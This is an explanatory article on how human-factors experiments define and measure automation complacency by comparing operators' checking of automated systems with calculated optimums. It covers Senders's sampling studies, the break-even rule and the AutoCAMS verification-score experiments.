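# Experiments that compare how often people check automation with a calculated optimum

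## What would show that an operator checks automation too little?

In human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, automation complacency is an operator's failure to check an automated system as much as the job requires. The operator supervises a system such as an aircraft's autopilot or a plant's control program and steps in when it fails, usually while doing other work as well. *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction* (Prinzel, 2002), a report for NASA, describes airline pilots as monitors of automation who intervene only in an emergency. Because good automation seldom fails, the operator finds nothing wrong on nearly every check.

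Accident investigators used the word "complacency" before experimenters did. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines jet crashed just after take-off from Detroit, killing 154 people. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, which required them to confirm that the flaps and slats on the wings were extended, and the system that should have warned them did not work. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on automation. The definitions used in that literature describe complacency as a state of mind. Earl Wiener, a pioneer of research on cockpit automation, wrote in 1981 of a "low index of suspicion", and a 1976 coding manual for aviation incident reports referred to self-satisfaction based on an unjustified assumption that all is well.

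A state of mind is hard to observe, and after an accident people are tempted to infer it from the accident itself. SKYbrary's *Complacency* (2024), an article in an aviation-safety reference work, describes the objection that defining complacency as overconfidence or self-satisfaction only replaces one label with another, without identifying anything to look for in an operator's behaviour.

The experiments that try to settle the matter therefore need to define automation complacency by behaviour, as checking an automated system less than a stated standard requires. The standard, called a benchmark or normative model, is a calculated figure for how much, or how often, an operator should check. Researchers call this checking "sampling" because a busy person cannot watch an instrument continuously, so they take a reading now and then. Undersampling is looking at fewer items of information than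 the benchmark requires, or looking less often.

The Detroit crash is unusually easy to judge because the airline's checklist required the crew to check the flaps before take-off, and they did not. A pilot who monitors an engine gauge for five hours has no such standard for how often to look. To show that this pilot looked too seldom, someone must first establish how often would have been enough.

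### The 1993 experiment

Early laboratory studies counted the failures that people missed, without calculating how often they should have checked. In 1989 Richard Thackray and Mark Touchstone had people perform a simulated air-traffic-control task for two hours, some of them with an automated aid that gave advice on avoiding collisions. The aid failed twice, once early and once late. Participants were slow to respond to the first failure but responded faster to the second, although the second should have caught them off guard if reliable help makes people complacent.

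Prinzel reports that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, thought the earlier result arose because the session was fairly short and participants had only one thing to monitor, whereas incident reports that mention complacency tend to come from crews doing several jobs at once. They therefore gave their participants more to do. Forty people took part across two experiments, each completing four 30-minute sessions on a personal-computer flight simulation. In the main version, they had three tasks at once. They tracked a moving target by hand, managed the aircraft's fuel, and stepped in when an automated routine that monitored the aircraft's systems failed to deal with a malfunction.

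The experimenters varied the reliability of that routine, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it caught. Prinzel gives the levels as 87.5% and 56.25%, so out of every sixteen malfunctions, the better routine left two for the human and the worse one left seven. Reliability stayed at one level throughout for some participants and switched between the two every ten minutes for others.

Parasuraman and colleagues found that participants detected 33% of automation failures when the automation's reliability was constant and 82% when it varied. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a separate test where monitoring the system was the only task, people detected nearly every failure, and the automation's reliability made no difference. The researchers presented these results as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

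People working with the 56.25% routine, which missed almost half of all malfunctions, did as badly as people working with the 87.5% routine. This fits poorly with the common picture of an operator who grows complacent because the machine never fails. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that the consistency of the automation's reliability mattered, rather than its level. In 1997, Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the monitoring display to the centre of the screen to see whether a better position would help. It did not, and they found the same difference between constant and variable reliability, so an awkwardly placed display is an unlikely cause of the misses.

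The 1993 experiment recorded whether participants responded to failures, but it did not measure monitoring. Its conclusion that they monitored poorly was an inference from the failures they missed. The single-task result supports part of that inference. It shows that the malfunctions were plain enough to see, so participants who missed them in the three-task version must have had their attention elsewhere. But they had been told to do two other tasks, which required some of their attention. The number of misses does not show whether their attention was away from the automation for too much of the time.

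### Why a missed failure is weak evidence

Neville Moray, a psychologist who had long studied how people monitor instruments, made this objection with Toshiyuki Inagaki in 2000 and again on his own in 2003. They argued that an operator with several instruments to watch can look at only one at a time, so looking at one takes time from the rest. The best way to divide the looks depends on how quickly each instrument changes and how important it is. Even an operator who follows that division exactly will sometimes be looking at the wrong place when something rare and brief goes wrong. A miss is therefore compatible with perfect monitoring, and showing complacency requires evidence that the operator looked less often than the optimum.

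Moray called operators complacent if they check less often than the optimum, eutactic (from the Greek for "well ordered") if they check exactly as often, and sceptical if they check more often. Scepticism is easy to overlook because a sceptical operator tends to catch more failures than a eutactic one, and so looks better in any experiment that counts only failures caught. But a sceptical operator also gives other tasks less attention than they should get.

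An operator can miss a failure without checking too little. Suppose, as an invented example, that an operator has to watch a gauge alongside other work, and that the best division of attention calls for one look at the gauge every ten seconds. (There are formulas for deriving such an interval, but here it is simply given.) The operator looks at 0 seconds, 10, 20 and so on, and always recognises a fault on seeing one. The needle jumps into the red at 12 seconds and drops back at 16. The operator sees a normal reading at both 10 and 20 seconds, and so misses the failure without having made a mistake.

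Even a eutactic operator, who checks at the optimal rate, will miss some failures. If the optimum is a look every ten seconds, and failures last four seconds and begin at random moments, the eutactic operator misses 60% of them. A complacent operator who looks every 20 seconds misses 80%, and a sceptical one who looks every five seconds misses 20%. A single missed failure is therefore weak evidence of complacency, because it is only a third more likely with the complacent operator than with the eutactic one. A caught failure doesn't prove good monitoring either, since the complacent operator catches one in five.

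Over many failures, the three operators' miss rates would become distinguishable. But to interpret those rates, the investigator would need to know that correct monitoring misses 60% of failures, and that figure depends on the ten-second optimum. An investigator who already has that optimum might as well count how often each operator looks and compare the count with the optimum.

An operator can also look straight at a failure and still miss it. SKYbrary notes that detecting a signal depends on how far it stands out from the background and how much evidence the observer wants before acting, and that neither depends on how often the observer looks. *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) describes how this could happen in breast-cancer screening, where software marks suspicious areas on an X-ray. A reader notices a moderately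 suspicious feature and would have called the patient back if working alone. Instead, the reader waits for the software to mark the feature, and when it doesn't, does not call the patient back. The reader searched the whole image but required more evidence before acting. An experiment that scored only the missed cancer would not distinguish this reader from one who never examined that part of the image.

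Alberdi and colleagues also describe the opposite case, in which people search less for reasons other than overreliance. A very sensitive alerting tool tends to produce false alarms, and working through them leaves less time to search for what the tool has missed. In their study of screening software, they found that the tool made some decisions worse in ways they could not attribute to complacency, and that these effects could occur in readers who said they mistrusted the software.

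Moray also objected on moral grounds. He and Inagaki wrote that to call behaviour complacent is "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", when the cause may be poor system design. *Complacency*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, reproduces the passage. If the optimal operator misses 60% of the failures on some gauge, telling operators to be more vigilant will at best make them sceptical, and they will neglect something else. The remedy would be an alarm, or a gauge that holds its reading until someone has seen it.

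### What the comparison between groups can show

The 1993 result is stronger evidence than a count of misses alone because it compares two groups that had the same displays and the same competing tasks. People with variable automation caught 82% of its failures, so that rate was achievable, and the other group fell far short of it.

The argument is reasonable, but it treats the better-scoring group as the standard without showing that this group checked the automation the right amount. People whose automation repeatedly changed for the worse may have become sceptical, in Moray's sense, and watched it more than they needed to. The 33% group might then have been eutactic, or complacent by much less than the gap suggests. Detection rates cannot distinguish these possibilities. A record of when participants looked at the automation might have, but the study did not keep one.

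*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* later supplied the missing optimum for a task of this kind. It models a flight simulation with several tasks, one of them automated, and calculates how efficient each way of dividing attention is. In this model the best strategy is the same however reliable the automation is. If that is right, two groups who sampled the automated task at different rates cannot both have been eutactic. Applied to data from earlier experiments, the model showed that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently. That result alone favours the complacency reading, but their monitoring became more efficient over time, which the paper treats as inconsistent with complacency as the cause of their poor results.

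The second finding counts against the version of complacency in which people become less watchful as their trust grows. It counts less against the plain behavioural definition, under which checking too little is still complacency even if the shortfall is shrinking. We also can't tell from a high cost alone whether people checked too rarely or at the wrong times. Still, the paper shows why an optimum matters, because the same kind of data that had seemed to show complacency supported a different explanation when compared with one.

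### Measuring the checking separately from the result

In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the field, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) accepted the central point that researchers should measure complacency independently of its outcome. Parasuraman had led the 1993 experiment. The two still held that complacency was real. They concluded that it occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for the operator's attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that simple practice does not remove it.

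*Complacency as a Causal Factor in Accidents*, by Innes-Jones, summarises a working definition of complacency in three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, the person monitors it less often than some optimum, and this deficient monitoring observably affects the system's performance. The third part makes complacency depend on the outcome, so an operator who hardly ever checks the automation would not count as complacent during a month in which it happened not to fail. The second part matters most for measurement because researchers can establish it whether or not anything goes wrong. An experiment can then test whether checking too little leads to missed failures or wrong decisions, instead of assuming that it does.

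Innes-Jones, a safety consultant writing for chemical engineers, also points out that the definition applies only where somebody knows what optimal monitoring would be, which is not the case for most of the accidents that people blame on complacency. Nobody has calculated, for example, how often a construction worker should think about a hard hat. SKYbrary calls the optimal rate for supervising automation very difficult to define, and a few lines later impossible. If it is impossible, no one can ever prove complacency.

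That may well be true of a working cockpit or control room. But in a laboratory, the experimenters build the process that the operator supervises. They decide how often it fails and which readings would reveal the failure, and they can hide each reading until the operator clicks on it, so that the computer records every look.

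## How can the right amount of checking be calculated?

Experimenters who control a task can calculate how much checking it requires from how fast the information changes, from the drawbacks and possible benefits of a check, or from a list of the readings that would confirm what the automation reports. These methods can lead to different conclusions about the same operator, so readers need to know which one the experimenters used to interpret a finding of complacency.

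### How fast the information changes

A gauge that changes slowly needs checking less often than one that changes quickly. The sampling theorem, which Claude Shannon set out in a 1949 paper on communication, quantifies this. Engineers treat a varying signal as a sum of regular waves of different frequencies. The frequency of the fastest wave is the signal's bandwidth, W, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). According to the theorem, samples taken at least 2W times a second, or twice per cycle of the fastest wave, are enough to reconstruct the whole signal.

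If the fastest swing of a needle, up, down and back again, takes ten seconds, then W is 0.1 Hz and the operator needs to look 0.2 times a second, or once every five seconds. In fact the looks must come slightly more often than that, because two looks per cycle could both catch the needle passing through its midpoint. An operator who looked only every ten seconds would find the needle at the same point each time and might think it was stationary. An operator who can read the needle's speed as well as its position gets two measurements from each look, and so needs only W looks a second, or one every ten seconds in this example.

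The psychologist John Senders proposed that a good observer of several instruments would look at each of them 2W times a second. In an experiment he published in 1964, five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. The pointers moved at random, with bandwidths of 0.08, 0.16, 0.32 and 0.64 Hz, while a camera filmed the students' eyes. As Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter report in *Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (2018), the rate of looking rose with bandwidth in very nearly a straight line:

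looks per second = 0.05 + 2.44W

This comes to 1.61 looks a second on the fastest dial, where the theorem requires 1.28, and 0.25 on the slowest, where it requires 0.16. The students looked at every dial more often than the theorem requires, which makes them mildly sceptical in Moray's terms.

In Senders's later experiments, five high-school students watched six dials with bandwidths from 0.03 to 0.48 Hz. The total bandwidth was still 1.2 Hz, but the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. The students looked at the fastest dial 0.47 times a second, about half the 0.96 that the theorem requires, and at the slowest 0.20 times a second, more than three times the required 0.06. So the same students were complacent about the fastest dial and sceptical about the slowest. Senders thought they might have been forgetting where the slow pointers stood and looking again to remind themselves.

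The students may also have been able to read the pointers' speed. If so, the fastest dial needed only 0.48 looks a second, and the students who seemed to be looking half as often as they should were almost exactly eutactic. The verdict on the fastest dial therefore depends on what we assume a person takes in at a glance. Assuming that people can read the pointers' speed can't explain everything, though, since they could presumably do so just as well when there were four dials.

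The same arithmetic shows when a task is too much for anyone. Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966), in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, put the average look at an aircraft-type instrument at about 0.4 seconds, including the time to move the eyes there. That allows 2.5 looks a second, enough for a total bandwidth of 1.25 Hz, so six dials totalling 1.2 Hz were nearly a full load. With a seventh dial of 0.2 Hz, the theorem would require 2.8 looks a second, more than even the most conscientious operator could make.

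### The replication with 86 participants

Senders could not record the pointers and the eyes together, so he could not test whether people looked at regular intervals or responded to the pointers' movements. Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter could test this because they tracked the eyes of 86 university students, 2,000 times a second, while the students watched seven 90-second videos of six dials with Senders's bandwidths. The students had to press the space bar when a pointer crossed its limit, and did so within half a second for about half of the crossings.

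On average, the students' rate of looking rose with bandwidth almost exactly as in the earlier six-dial experiments. But they did not look at the dials on a regular schedule. They were two to three times as likely to be looking at a dial when its pointer was near the limit as when it was 45 degrees away. They were also more likely to look at a fast-moving pointer, even on a dial that was usually slow. The rate of looking rose by 1.00 look a second for each extra hertz of bandwidth when the fastest dials were in the middle of the screen, but by only 0.44 when they were in the corners, where the eyes had further to travel.

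Senders had insisted that his theory applied only to experienced observers. Moray (1980), in *Human Information Processing and Supervisory Control*, agreed that practice was necessary. A beginner might check the dials in clockwise order, and matched the theorem only after several hours of practice. Moray inferred that practised observers had unconsciously learned how fast each pointer tended to move. The replication casts doubt on this, because its students had practised for 20 seconds on a single dial and still produced Senders's pattern. They had probably noticed movement out of the corner of the eye.

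The follow-up study *Expectancy or Salience?* (Eisma, Bakay and de Winter, 2023) supports that explanation. In the same task, people no longer spread their attention effectively across the dials when a viewing window followed their gaze and blocked their peripheral vision. Hiding each reading until the operator clicks on it has a similar drawback, because it also hides the movement that would normally attract the eye.

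### When the last reading should set the next look

The students' irregular looking was not necessarily a fault. The sampling theorem is about reconstructing a whole signal, but most operators only need to know whether a reading is within its limits, which Senders and colleagues call "check-reading". Reconstruction also uses the samples on both sides of a gap, so an operator who relied on it would learn only afterwards that a reading had crossed a limit. Senders and colleagues acknowledged that the students in the 1964 experiment had been check-reading too. How often the students looked at a dial was proportional to its bandwidth only because all the pointers swung equally widely and had equally distant limits. A dial with more distant limits would have needed fewer looks at the same bandwidth.

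For check-reading, the best time for the next look depends on what the operator saw last. Jerome Elkind worked out the relationship in the 1966 report. Suppose a signal varies around zero with standard deviation σ, the operator has just read the value Y, and the limit is at H. Let ρ be the correlation between two readings a given time apart. It starts at 1 and falls towards 0 as the gap lengthens. The best forecast of the signal after that time is ρY, and the standard deviation of the forecast's error is σ√(1 − ρ²). As time passes, the forecast drifts back towards the average and becomes less certain. The operator should look again when

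ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = H

where n depends on how large a chance of being over the limit the operator will accept. For a 5% chance, n is 1.645.

An invented gauge has a standard deviation of 10 and a limit at 15, and the correlation between its readings decays exponentially with the time between them, reaching 37% after ten seconds. If the needle is at 0, the operator can wait 8.9 seconds before looking again. If it is at 5, the wait should be 3.3 seconds, and at 10 only 0.6 seconds. Someone who looked every five seconds regardless of the reading would look more often than necessary in the first case and take too much risk in the other two. An investigator who compared only the average interval with a fixed optimum would miss both errors.

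Both calculations require knowing how the signal varies over time, but Parasuraman and Manzey objected in their review that the frequency content of many real information sources cannot be computed. The bandwidth of a laboratory pointer is known because the experimenter sets it. It is hard to say what the bandwidth of a message that a valve has stuck would be, since the message is not a wave. Sudden failures are a problem even for an ordinary gauge. If a needle stays still for a year and then jumps, the jump contains waves of unlimited frequency, so under the theorem the operator would have to watch it continuously. We need some other benchmark for an automated aid that is usually right and occasionally wrong.

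### What a check costs and what it saves

Bandwidth also doesn't account for how important an instrument is. In 1950 Paul Fitts and colleagues studied where 40 pilots looked while landing, and used the number of looks at each instrument to measure its importance to the flight. Moray later suggested that the pilots might instead have been looking more often at the instruments with the fastest pointers. Nobody could settle the question, because Fitts's team had not recorded how the pointers moved.

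Elkind's formula has a related gap because it needs an acceptable chance of being over the limit, which can't be calculated from the signal. A 5% chance might be far too cautious for a fuel-economy display but reckless for a reactor. Senders and colleagues noted that an observer loses something by looking and something by leaving an excessive value undetected, and that these two losses together determine the probability at which a look becomes worthwhile. In the same year, Jaime Carbonell published a model in which an operator divides attention among several instruments. The risk of ignoring an instrument combines the chance that it has passed its limit, which grows with the time since the last look, with the loss from missing this. The operator should look at the instrument with the highest risk.

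Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, combined the cost and the value of looking in a single sampling model. *On How Often the Supervisor Should Sample* (Sheridan, 1970) gives a procedure for choosing the wait between looks that earns the supervisor the most, assuming that the supervisor resets the controls after each look. Moray explains that longer waits spread the cost of a look over more time, but a reading loses value as it ages because it becomes a poorer guide to the present. He says the best time to look again is when the remaining value of the last reading exceeds the cost per unit of time by the most.

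Suppose that a look costs 20 points, and that a fresh reading is worth 10 points a second, decaying exponentially to 37% of that after 20 seconds. Moray's version of the rule then gives a wait of about 7.7 seconds. If the cost of a look doubles to 40 points, the best wait rises to about 12.1 seconds, even though the instrument behaves as before. Besides money or effort, the cost can include the chance that a look at one source makes the operator miss something on another, which Moray thought was the most interesting possibility. He and Inagaki later used the same competition for attention to explain why a perfect monitor misses failures.

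### The break-even rule

An operator with an automated aid often faces a simpler choice. The aid gives one answer, and the operator either checks it or acts on it straight away. Four quantities decide whether checking is worth it:

- p is the chance that the automation is wrong.
- d is the chance that a check reveals the error, if there is one.
- L is the loss that the operator avoids by catching the error.
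- c is the cost of the check, including any other work that it delays.

A check saves something only if the automation is wrong and the check reveals it. The chance of both is p × d, so the average saving from a check is p × d × L. The operator pays c every time, whether or not there was anything to find. The operator should therefore check when

p × d × L > c

Suppose that an aid is wrong once in 50 answers, that a check reveals 90% of its errors, that an uncaught error costs $1,000 and that a check costs $5. Each check then saves an average of 0.02 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $18, which is more than the check costs, so the operator should check every answer. If the aid improves until it is wrong once in 500 answers, the saving falls to $1.80 and the operator should stop checking. The break-even error rate is c / (d × L), which here is $5 / (0.9 × $1,000), or one in 180.

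Under the break-even rule, an operator who never checks a sufficiently reliable aid is eutactic rather than complacent, and an operator who keeps checking that aid is sceptical. When an uncaught error would cost more, checking is worthwhile even for a more reliable aid. If the error costs $1 million and the other figures stay the same, checking is worthwhile if the aid is wrong at least once in 180,000 answers.

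The rule is only as accurate as its inputs, and p is particularly difficult. An experimenter who programs the aid's errors knows p exactly, but operators have to estimate it from experience, and they have little to go on when errors are rare. Moray warned that operators may come to treat a very rare event as one that never happens, and stop checking its source because they have never found anything there. Checking also helps operators estimate p, a benefit the simple rule leaves out. Someone who stops checking because the aid has been reliable may not notice when it becomes less reliable.

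The rule also assumes that checking does no harm. A hurried or confusing check might lead an operator to reject a correct answer, and the expected loss from that error should be added to c.

The calculated optimum also depends on whose costs are used. Sheridan and Rouse had people predict a randomly varying signal and found that they departed from the best strategy in consistent ways, for instance by avoiding long prediction intervals when these would have been better. They also calculated the task features for which each person's behaviour would have been closest to optimal. This is a useful way to find out whether someone has misjudged the task, but if investigators can choose p, L and c after seeing the results, they can make almost any amount of checking look right. They therefore have to set the costs beforehand, as in experiments that charge participants a stated price for each check.

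### What it takes to confirm a diagnosis

The remaining kind of benchmark is a checklist of everything that an operator must see to confirm a diagnosis. The operator meets it by checking every item, so the experimenter needs no bandwidths or prices to set it. The main experiments with AutoCAMS, a simulated spacecraft life-support system, use such a checklist.

For example, an automated aid might report that a house is cold because the heating pump has failed. Cold radiators fit that diagnosis, but they would also fit a boiler that has gone out or a thermostat that has been turned down. To rule those out, the owner has to find that the boiler is hot, the thermostat is set high enough, and a flow meter shows no water moving, which puts three readings on the list. An owner who checks only two of them before ordering a new pump has undersampled, because one of the other explanations is still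 possible.

Three readings are enough only if the list of possible faults is complete. A blocked pipe and a dead pump would both leave the boiler hot, the thermostat set high and the water still. If the pipe can block, the owner also needs a test that distinguishes the two faults, such as feeling whether the motor is running. So the experimenter must know every fault that can occur and how each would affect the readings. That is much harder in a real plant than in a simulation, because something may break in a way nobody has thought of.

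The checklist doesn't account for how likely the aid is to be wrong. The owner has to check the same readings whether the aid makes a mistake once in ten diagnoses or once in ten thousand. Suppose the owner has confirmed everything except that the boiler is hot, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it has gone out, and ordering the wrong repair would waste $200. If looking at the boiler is certain to settle the matter, it saves 20 cents on average. If looking also means a trip to a freezing cellar that the owner would pay $1 to avoid, the owner should skip it under the break-even rule. Skipping it makes the owner complacent under the checklist but eutactic under the break-even rule, even though both calculations are correct.

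Rejecting a diagnosis also takes fewer checks than confirming one. If the aid has diagnosed a pump fault and only one thing has gone wrong, an owner who finds the boiler cold can rule out the pump without looking at anything else. The number of readings someone opened is therefore a fairer test when the aid was right, or when the person accepted its diagnosis, than when the person found the error and stopped.

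The methods also give different kinds of answer. Calculating from the signal gives a rate of looking. Calculating from costs gives either a rate, as in Sheridan's model, or a decision whether to check at all, as in the break-even rule. A checklist gives neither, because it applies only once there is a diagnosis to confirm. It does not specify how often the operator should look at the system when the aid reports nothing, so an operator could verify every diagnosis completely and still miss a fault that the aid never reported.

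## How do the fault-management experiments measure checking?

Researchers at the Technical University of Berlin applied the checklist method in a series of experiments with the spacecraft simulation AutoCAMS, which descends from the Cabin Air Management System (CAMS). *A conceptual framework for designing micro-worlds for complex work domains* (2000) presents CAMS as an example of a micro-world, a small computer simulation of a complex job. The developers of CAMS wrote it for the European Space Agency to study performance and mental stress in a closed cabin, according to *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition*, which used a simplified version from Berlin.

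### One fault, from alarm to repair

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) describe the AutoCAMS task in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*. Five subsystems automatically keep oxygen, nitrogen (and with it cabin pressure), carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within their target ranges. Occasionally the oxygen or nitrogen subsystem, but never any other, develops one of nine malfunctions, which include blocked, leaking and stuck-open valves and defective sensors.

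If a valve in the oxygen subsystem blocks, a red master alarm lights up and a counter starts showing the time since the fault began. At the same time, the diagnostic aid, AFIRA (Automated Fault Identification and Recovery Agent), displays a message that gives the cause.

The operator can accept this diagnosis at once or check it first by clicking on a tank, a flow meter or a graph of a subsystem's recent history. Each click shows the reading for 10 seconds. When satisfied, the operator chooses the matching repair order from a maintenance menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the oxygen subsystem by hand. If the order was correct, the alarm then turns green and automatic control resumes. Otherwise, the alarm stays red and the operator has to continue by hand until a correct repair is complete.

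The operator also has two other jobs. One is to record the carbon dioxide level every 60 seconds, and an entry counts as punctual only if it is made within five seconds of the full minute. The other is to click as fast as possible on a "communication link" icon, which appears at random intervals about twice a minute. Both jobs continue during a fault, so an operator who stops to verify a diagnosis may be late with them. The 1993 experiment found that people detected failures poorly only when they had other tasks to do, and AutoCAMS also makes them divide their attention between tasks.

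Manzey and colleagues built three versions of AFIRA with different degrees of automation. The least automated version gives only a diagnosis, and the operator works out what to do about it. The next version adds a list of recommended actions, which the operator carries out. With the most automated version, the operator only has to confirm the diagnosis and the plan, and AFIRA then does the rest, including controlling the subsystem during the repair. The diagnosis and the readings that would confirm it are the same in all three versions, so the researchers could hold every participant to the same benchmark.

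### Why the computer hides the readings

Participants have to click each time they want to see a reading, so the researchers can measure checking from the computer's log, without an eye tracker. The log records which readings each person opened, in what order and at what time.

Someone who never opened the oxygen flow reading cannot have used it to check the diagnosis, so a low count of opened readings in the log is firm evidence of incomplete checking. A full count doesn't guarantee that the person checked properly, because they may have opened a reading and then looked away, or looked at the number without thinking about it.

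Hiding the readings also makes checking more work than it would be on a panel that always shows them. Similar faults often differ only in how two readings relate, so the operator has to open both within a few seconds or remember the first while looking at the second. People who skip a reading in AutoCAMS might have glanced at it if it had been visible. The experiments measure how much people check when each look takes a deliberate action, as it does on a modern display where the operator has to call up a page to see a value.

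### How the researchers built the benchmark

The Berlin researchers derived their benchmark by task analysis, breaking the job into steps and working out what each step requires. They had a complete list of the simulation's malfunctions and the symptoms of each, so they could identify the necessary parameters for a given diagnosis, which are the readings that would confirm it and rule out all the others. Manzey and colleagues call the result a normative model of eutactic sampling, borrowing Moray and Inagaki's term, and credit Bahner, Hüper and Manzey with first using the approach in 2008.

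The number of necessary parameters depends on the fault. The simplest faults require two readings, and those of medium complexity require three or four. The most complex require two readings and two test actions, because the readings alone fit two different faults. A test action is a change the operator makes to the system to see how it responds. In a hypothetical case, a flow meter that shows zero could mean that a valve is blocked or the meter is broken. If the operator opens the valve by hand and the oxygen in the cabin rises, gas is getting through, so the meter must be broken.

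Other readings are useful for checking a diagnosis but not essential. For example, two current values may be enough to identify a problem, while a history graph might show when it began. The researchers call these useful readings and the necessary parameters together the "relevant parameters".

### The verification score

To compare an operator with the benchmark, the researchers calculate a fraction:

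verification score = benchmark parameters that the operator opened / all parameters in the benchmark

A score of 0 means the operator acted on the diagnosis without opening any of the readings, and 1 means the operator opened them all. For the most complex faults, each test action the operator performs correctly counts the same as a reading. Only checks made between the alarm and the first repair order count, because later checks can't have influenced the decision.

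The same clicks can produce different scores depending on which set of parameters the researchers use. Suppose AFIRA reports a blocked oxygen valve. The necessary parameters are the oxygen tank level and the oxygen flow, and the relevant parameters are those two plus the oxygen history graph, the nitrogen flow and the pressure history graph. (This list is invented, but AutoCAMS offers these kinds of reading.) An operator who opens the tank level, the oxygen flow and the oxygen history graph before ordering the repair scores 2/2, or 1, on the necessary parameters and 3/5, or 0.6, on the relevant ones.

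The two scores can rank people in opposite orders. A second operator opens everything except the tank level. That covers four of the five relevant parameters, for a score of 0.8, which is higher than the first operator's 0.6. But the second operator has seen only one of the two necessary readings, which gives a score of 0.5, and still can't be sure that the diagnosis is right.

It therefore matters which score an experiment reports. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), counted relevant parameters, so we can't tell from their participants' average of 60% how often people left a diagnosis unconfirmed. Manzey and colleagues calculated both scores in their first experiment but only the stricter one, based on the necessary parameters, in their second. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had already described that second experiment more briefly in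 *Misuse of automation* (2010), so the two publications are not independent evidence.

The studies also began counting at slightly different points. Bahner and colleagues used an earlier version of AutoCAMS, in which operators had to click on an icon to confirm that they had noticed the alarm, and only readings opened after that click counted. Manzey and colleagues counted from the alarm itself, so their rule would also have included readings opened between the alarm and the click.

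Different checking habits can produce the same average score. Over ten simple faults, someone who opens both necessary readings nine times and neither of them once will average 0.9, having accepted one diagnosis unchecked. Someone who opens both readings eight times and only one of them on the other two occasions will also average 0.9, but will have accepted two diagnoses that were still ambiguous. And because no score can exceed 1, an operator who opens far more readings than necessary gets the same score as a eutactic operator, who checks the optimal amount.

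The researchers measured routine checking mostly on faults that AFIRA had diagnosed correctly, because participants could stop checking early if a reading contradicted the diagnosis. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, AFIRA correctly diagnosed 18 faults in a row, six in each of three 40-minute blocks, then misdiagnosed an extra fault at the end.

### Verification time

The researchers also recorded verification time, the number of seconds from the alarm to the first repair order, correct or not. With the most automated aid in the second experiment, verification time ended when the operator confirmed or vetoed AFIRA's proposal.

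Two people may open the same readings but spend different amounts of time on them, so verification time can reveal haste that the score doesn't measure. But the task analysis doesn't specify how long a proper check should take, so a short time could mean a careless check or a practised one.

Manzey and colleagues found that people using the most automated version of the aid took less time than people using the least automated version, and interpreted this as less effort spent on verification. But part of the difference may come from the controls, because people with the least automated version had to find a repair order in a menu while the clock was running, whereas people with the most automated version only had to confirm AFIRA's proposal. The verification score is less open to this objection because it doesn't depend on how quickly people can operate the menu.

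The design of an aid can also hide differences in how quickly operators accept its plan. Manzey and colleagues discuss a 2002 experiment by Lorenz and others that used essentially the same task but gave operators of the most automated aid a fixed period to veto its plan. The aid waited for that period to end even if an operator had decided to trust it sooner, so the time taken to order the repair could not show whether the operator had accepted the plan hastily.

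### What participants knew and what the experimenters told them

The participants were engineering students with no experience of the simulation, so the experimenters trained them to diagnose and manage the faults by hand before introducing AFIRA. Without this training, a low score could have meant only that they didn't know which readings to open. In the first experiment by Manzey and colleagues, 56 students trained for four and a half hours, and all of them passed a written test at the end. In the second, 88 students practised for about four hours and had to pass a 45-minute practical test the next day to continue.

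The training seems to have worked reasonably well. In the first block of the first experiment, before anyone had an aid, the four groups got 81% to 87% of their first repair orders right, so they usually knew how to tell the faults apart. An occasional missing reading may still reflect a gap in someone's knowledge rather than reliance on AFIRA.

The students then practised with AFIRA, which made no mistakes at this stage. The experimenters told them that it was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check its diagnoses before ordering a repair. Reichenbach and colleagues describe this as a warning to always cross-check. A student who accepted a diagnosis without checking it was therefore disregarding an instruction, much as the Detroit crew did when they skipped the taxi checklist. This makes the benchmark less arbitrary than a formula the operator has never heard of.

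However, the instruction was a general warning, less specific than an airline checklist, so students had to know from their training which readings a complete check required. They received a flat €70 for completing the study, and they did not know how often AFIRA would be wrong or how to weigh a wrong repair against a late carbon dioxide entry. They therefore could not have used the break-even rule to work out whether a check was worthwhile.

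The experimenters also tried to stop people from changing their behaviour as the end approached. In the second experiment, they told all the students to expect five 30-minute blocks, but some worked for one block and others for four.

### Checking while the alarm is silent

The verification score covers only the periods after AFIRA has reported a fault. In the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, 14 faults occurred in 100 minutes, so for much of the session there was no diagnosis to verify. AFIRA could still miss a fault during that time.

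Bahner and colleagues measured reliance on the alarm by how many times a minute people clicked to open a reading in the 120 seconds before a fault. They took a lower rate as a sign of more complacency. They scored an omission error if AFIRA did not report a fault and the operator had not activated the alarm by hand before a reading passed the outer boundary of its target range.

All 24 students had heard that AFIRA might fail. For half of them, it also missed two of the ten faults during training. To make sure these students noticed the misses, the experimenters asked them to write down every fault and gave them feedback after each of three 20-minute practice units. The other half trained with an aid that detected every fault. Before AFIRA missed any faults in the main session, the students who had experienced misses in training opened about 19 readings a minute, compared with about 14 for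 the others.

Unlike the verification score, this measure has no calculated optimum. Experiencing misses made students check more, at 19 clicks a minute instead of 14, but without an optimum we can't tell whether 14 was too few. As with the two groups in the 1993 experiment, the students who made 14 could have been checking the optimal amount (eutactic) and those who made 19 more than that (sceptical).

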